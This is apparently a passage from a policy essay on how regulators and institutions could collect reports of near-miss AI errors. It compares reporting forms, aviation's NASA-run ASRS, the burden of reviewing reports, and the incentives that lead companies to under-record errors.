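The EU's medical device regulation covers near-misses, because it defines serious incidents to include those that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health. An AI error that a person caught in time could therefore be reportable if the software is a medical device, but not if it recommends who gets a loan.

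### What voluntary guidance asks for

The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that organisations set up procedures to record and track reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts. This suggestion is broader than the EU's reporting duty because it doesn't depend on harm. But it covers only reported errors, so it wouldn't include a correction that a doctor makes without telling anyone. It also leaves each organisation to decide which errors count as near-misses.

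NIST's more general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organisations to include "appeal and override" in their plans for monitoring AI after deployment. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, asks them to keep event logs at least while a system is in use. An organisation could follow all of this and still learn little about caught errors if one team kept the logs, another received the near-miss reports, and nobody compared the two.

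In 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals use "blinded" reporting, which is also voluntary. Patient safety organisations would be obvious recipients of the reports because of their legal protections, but even with the guidance, a busy doctor may not see a corrected draft as a safety event.

### Would the proposed forms fit a caught error?

The OECD's framework and a template from Sidhu and colleagues specify what an incident report should contain. The OECD started with 88 possible questions from four existing sources and kept 29. Perset and colleagues make seven of these mandatory. With the Sidhu template, a reporter can submit an initial report and add to it later, and can mark dates and some other facts as known, estimated or unknown.

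Suppose a doctor wants to report the AI draft that gave 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5, which she corrected before signing.

| What an investigator would want to know | OECD framework | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|
| Did the error harm anyone? | Yes, the reporter can choose "hazard" or "serious hazard" as the severity | No separate field for near-misses |
| What harm could it have done? | Mandatory, but the list of harms is the same as for actual harm | Mandatory list of harms, plus a description of who was affected and how |
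| How did someone catch it? | No specific question | Only the date of detection |
| Who had already missed it, and which checks remained? | No specific question | An optional field on known safeguards |
| Why did the AI get it wrong? | Optional questions about the model and its training data | Mandatory, as suspected contributing factors |
| Who is reporting? | Role, affiliation and email address | First name, surname, affiliation and role |

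The OECD form fits better because the doctor can at least indicate that no harm had happened. In Sidhu and colleagues' template, she would have to tick "physical harm" and then explain that there wasn't any, so anyone who later counted the ticks could mistake her report for one of an injury. An extra box for harm that could have happened but didn't would solve this. They present their template as a starting point, so the box would be easy to add.

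How the doctor noticed the error may be the most useful thing she can report. Neither form has a question about this, although both have room for a free description.

Records kept under Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines could supply much of the rest automatically. The guidelines recommend that organisations record a system's inputs, outputs, version and settings, along with changes to its safeguards. The doctor would have to add only what the software couldn't record. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such detailed records conflicts with the aim of storing as little personal data as possible.

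They also have evidence that automatic monitoring needs human reports. In a study they cite of generative AI services in the cloud, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. Yet only six of the 11 AI developers whose published safety policies they examined explicitly describe a channel for reporting problems. (Companies may have channels that their policies don't mention.)

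A registry can accept near-misses and still contain few of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public disclosures about AI agents, and accepted events that had harmed nobody. Ninety-two of the disclosures were safety failures that no attacker had triggered. In 87 of those, somebody suffered a real consequence, which leaves at most five near-misses. Agents almost certainly have more near-misses than that, but people seldom publish them.

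### Why aviation keeps learning and punishment apart

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They distinguish reporting for learning, which helps others avoid the same mistake, from reporting for accountability, which makes those responsible correct the problem or pay for it. Few systems try to do both, because the two aims usually need different rules. For example, a pilot who expects a fine for reporting a mistake will probably not report it.

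The best-known system built for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set it up in 1975 but had the space agency NASA run it. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and corrects the mistake before meeting another aircraft. Her report would go through these steps:

1. She sends it to NASA, which has no power to punish her.
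2. NASA removes the details that could identify her.
3. NASA's staff look for hazards that others should know about, and send out warnings.
4. The FAA can't use the report to take action against her. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The FAA can still investigate the pilot and hold her accountable if it learns of her mistake in another way, such as from radar, but it doesn't use her report to do so.

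ASRS has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim note that it has revealed hazards that no other source had. They attribute its success partly to these protections and partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. The protections alone may not be enough. US railways have a similar system, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

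For AI, it is less clear whom such a system should protect. A pilot usually reports her own mistake, so protecting her removes her main reason for silence. A doctor who reports a bad AI draft is describing a fault in someone else's product, so she may have little to fear, but the manufacturer and the hospital may worry about lawsuits or lost customers. To have the same effect as ASRS, a reporting system would probably have to protect the organisations that hold the drafts as well as the people who correct them. Protecting organisations is harder to justify, because a company could use the protection to hide a fault it should have fixed.

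Wei and Heim have other doubts about copying aviation's approach to reporting. AI companies compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details. One of the FAA's other reporting programmes depends on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Aviation is also a single industry, whereas the same language model might draft prescriptions, contracts and police reports.

If nobody knows who sent a report, investigators can't ask follow-up questions, so a confidential system, in which a trusted body knows the name, is usually more useful than an anonymous one. Sidhu and colleagues' template has a field for the reporter's full name, which would work if the recipient could promise to keep the name confidential.

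Even a successful reporting system wouldn't show how often errors happen. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns against using reports from its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to estimate the total number of events or a stable trend.

### How many reports could anyone read?

Sidhu and colleagues cite a much broader proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that would require companies to report every AI incident, including near-misses, whatever its severity. Supporters argue that small harms can add up to something serious. The main objection is the amount of work for those who write the reports and those who have to read them.

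In the UC Davis pilot, the estimated 400 drafts with serious errors in two months work out to about 6.5 per physician per month. At that rate, a health system with 1,000 physicians would produce roughly 78,000 reports a year. ASRS has averaged a little over 40,000 a year for all US aviation.

If an expert spent ten minutes on each of the 78,000 reports, the reviews would take 13,000 hours a year, the work of about eight full-time staff. A large health system could afford this if the reports prevented serious injuries. But a national authority that received every report from every hospital would soon have more than it could read, and most would describe errors it already knew about.

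Wei and Heim describe systems that avoid this by passing reports up through several levels. For nuclear incidents, countries collect reports nationally and send only those that are more widely useful to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A hospital could likewise keep its own near-misses, tell the manufacturer about each distinct fault, and send a national body only the faults that might affect other hospitals. The hospital should also report how often each fault occurred, because 50 identical corrections are more worrying than one.

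Most people who catch an AI error would probably report it to somebody nearby. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A doctor is similarly more likely to complain to her hospital's IT department than to a regulator, so the IT department needs to know which complaints to pass on.

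Adding a new duty for each industry could make reporting more fragmented. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 incident reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A company whose AI tool makes the same mistake in a hospital and a bank could have to report it on two incompatible forms.

### The incentive to record less

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from keeping the records it depends on. A company that must report the faults it knows about can reduce its workload by finding fewer of them. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms sometimes keep less documentation because they fear it will be used against them in court. A company that immediately deletes its AI drafts has fewer near-misses to report, and may look safer than a competitor that keeps and studies its drafts.

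Vague definitions make it easier to avoid a duty. Wei and Heim describe a car manufacturer that denied to US investigators that a problem was related to safety, then recalled cars because of it. Some US states used to exempt companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, even when the thieves had also taken the key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A duty to report any AI error that "could have caused harm" would be much easier to dispute, since the company would be judging harm that never happened.

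Legal protection can encourage reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. But legal protection may not be enough, since protection from punishment wasn't enough at the Dutch chemical plant.

Penalties for failing to report may work for serious harm, because an injured patient or her family can complain, and the authority can then ask why it never received a report. A near-miss has no victim, so a company that conceals one is unlikely to be caught. The authority would need a second source to compare with the company's reports. Aviation has such sources for collisions with birds and other wildlife, because reports also come from air traffic staff and at least nine other sources. One study estimated that the FAA receives reports of 91% of such collisions with commercial aircraft.

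For AI, the second source could be the automatic log. If a hospital reported three near-misses in a year, but its log showed that doctors had changed 2,000 doses in AI drafts, an inspector would have good reason to check a sample of those changes. This would work only if the law required the log to include what people changed, and Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't clearly require that.
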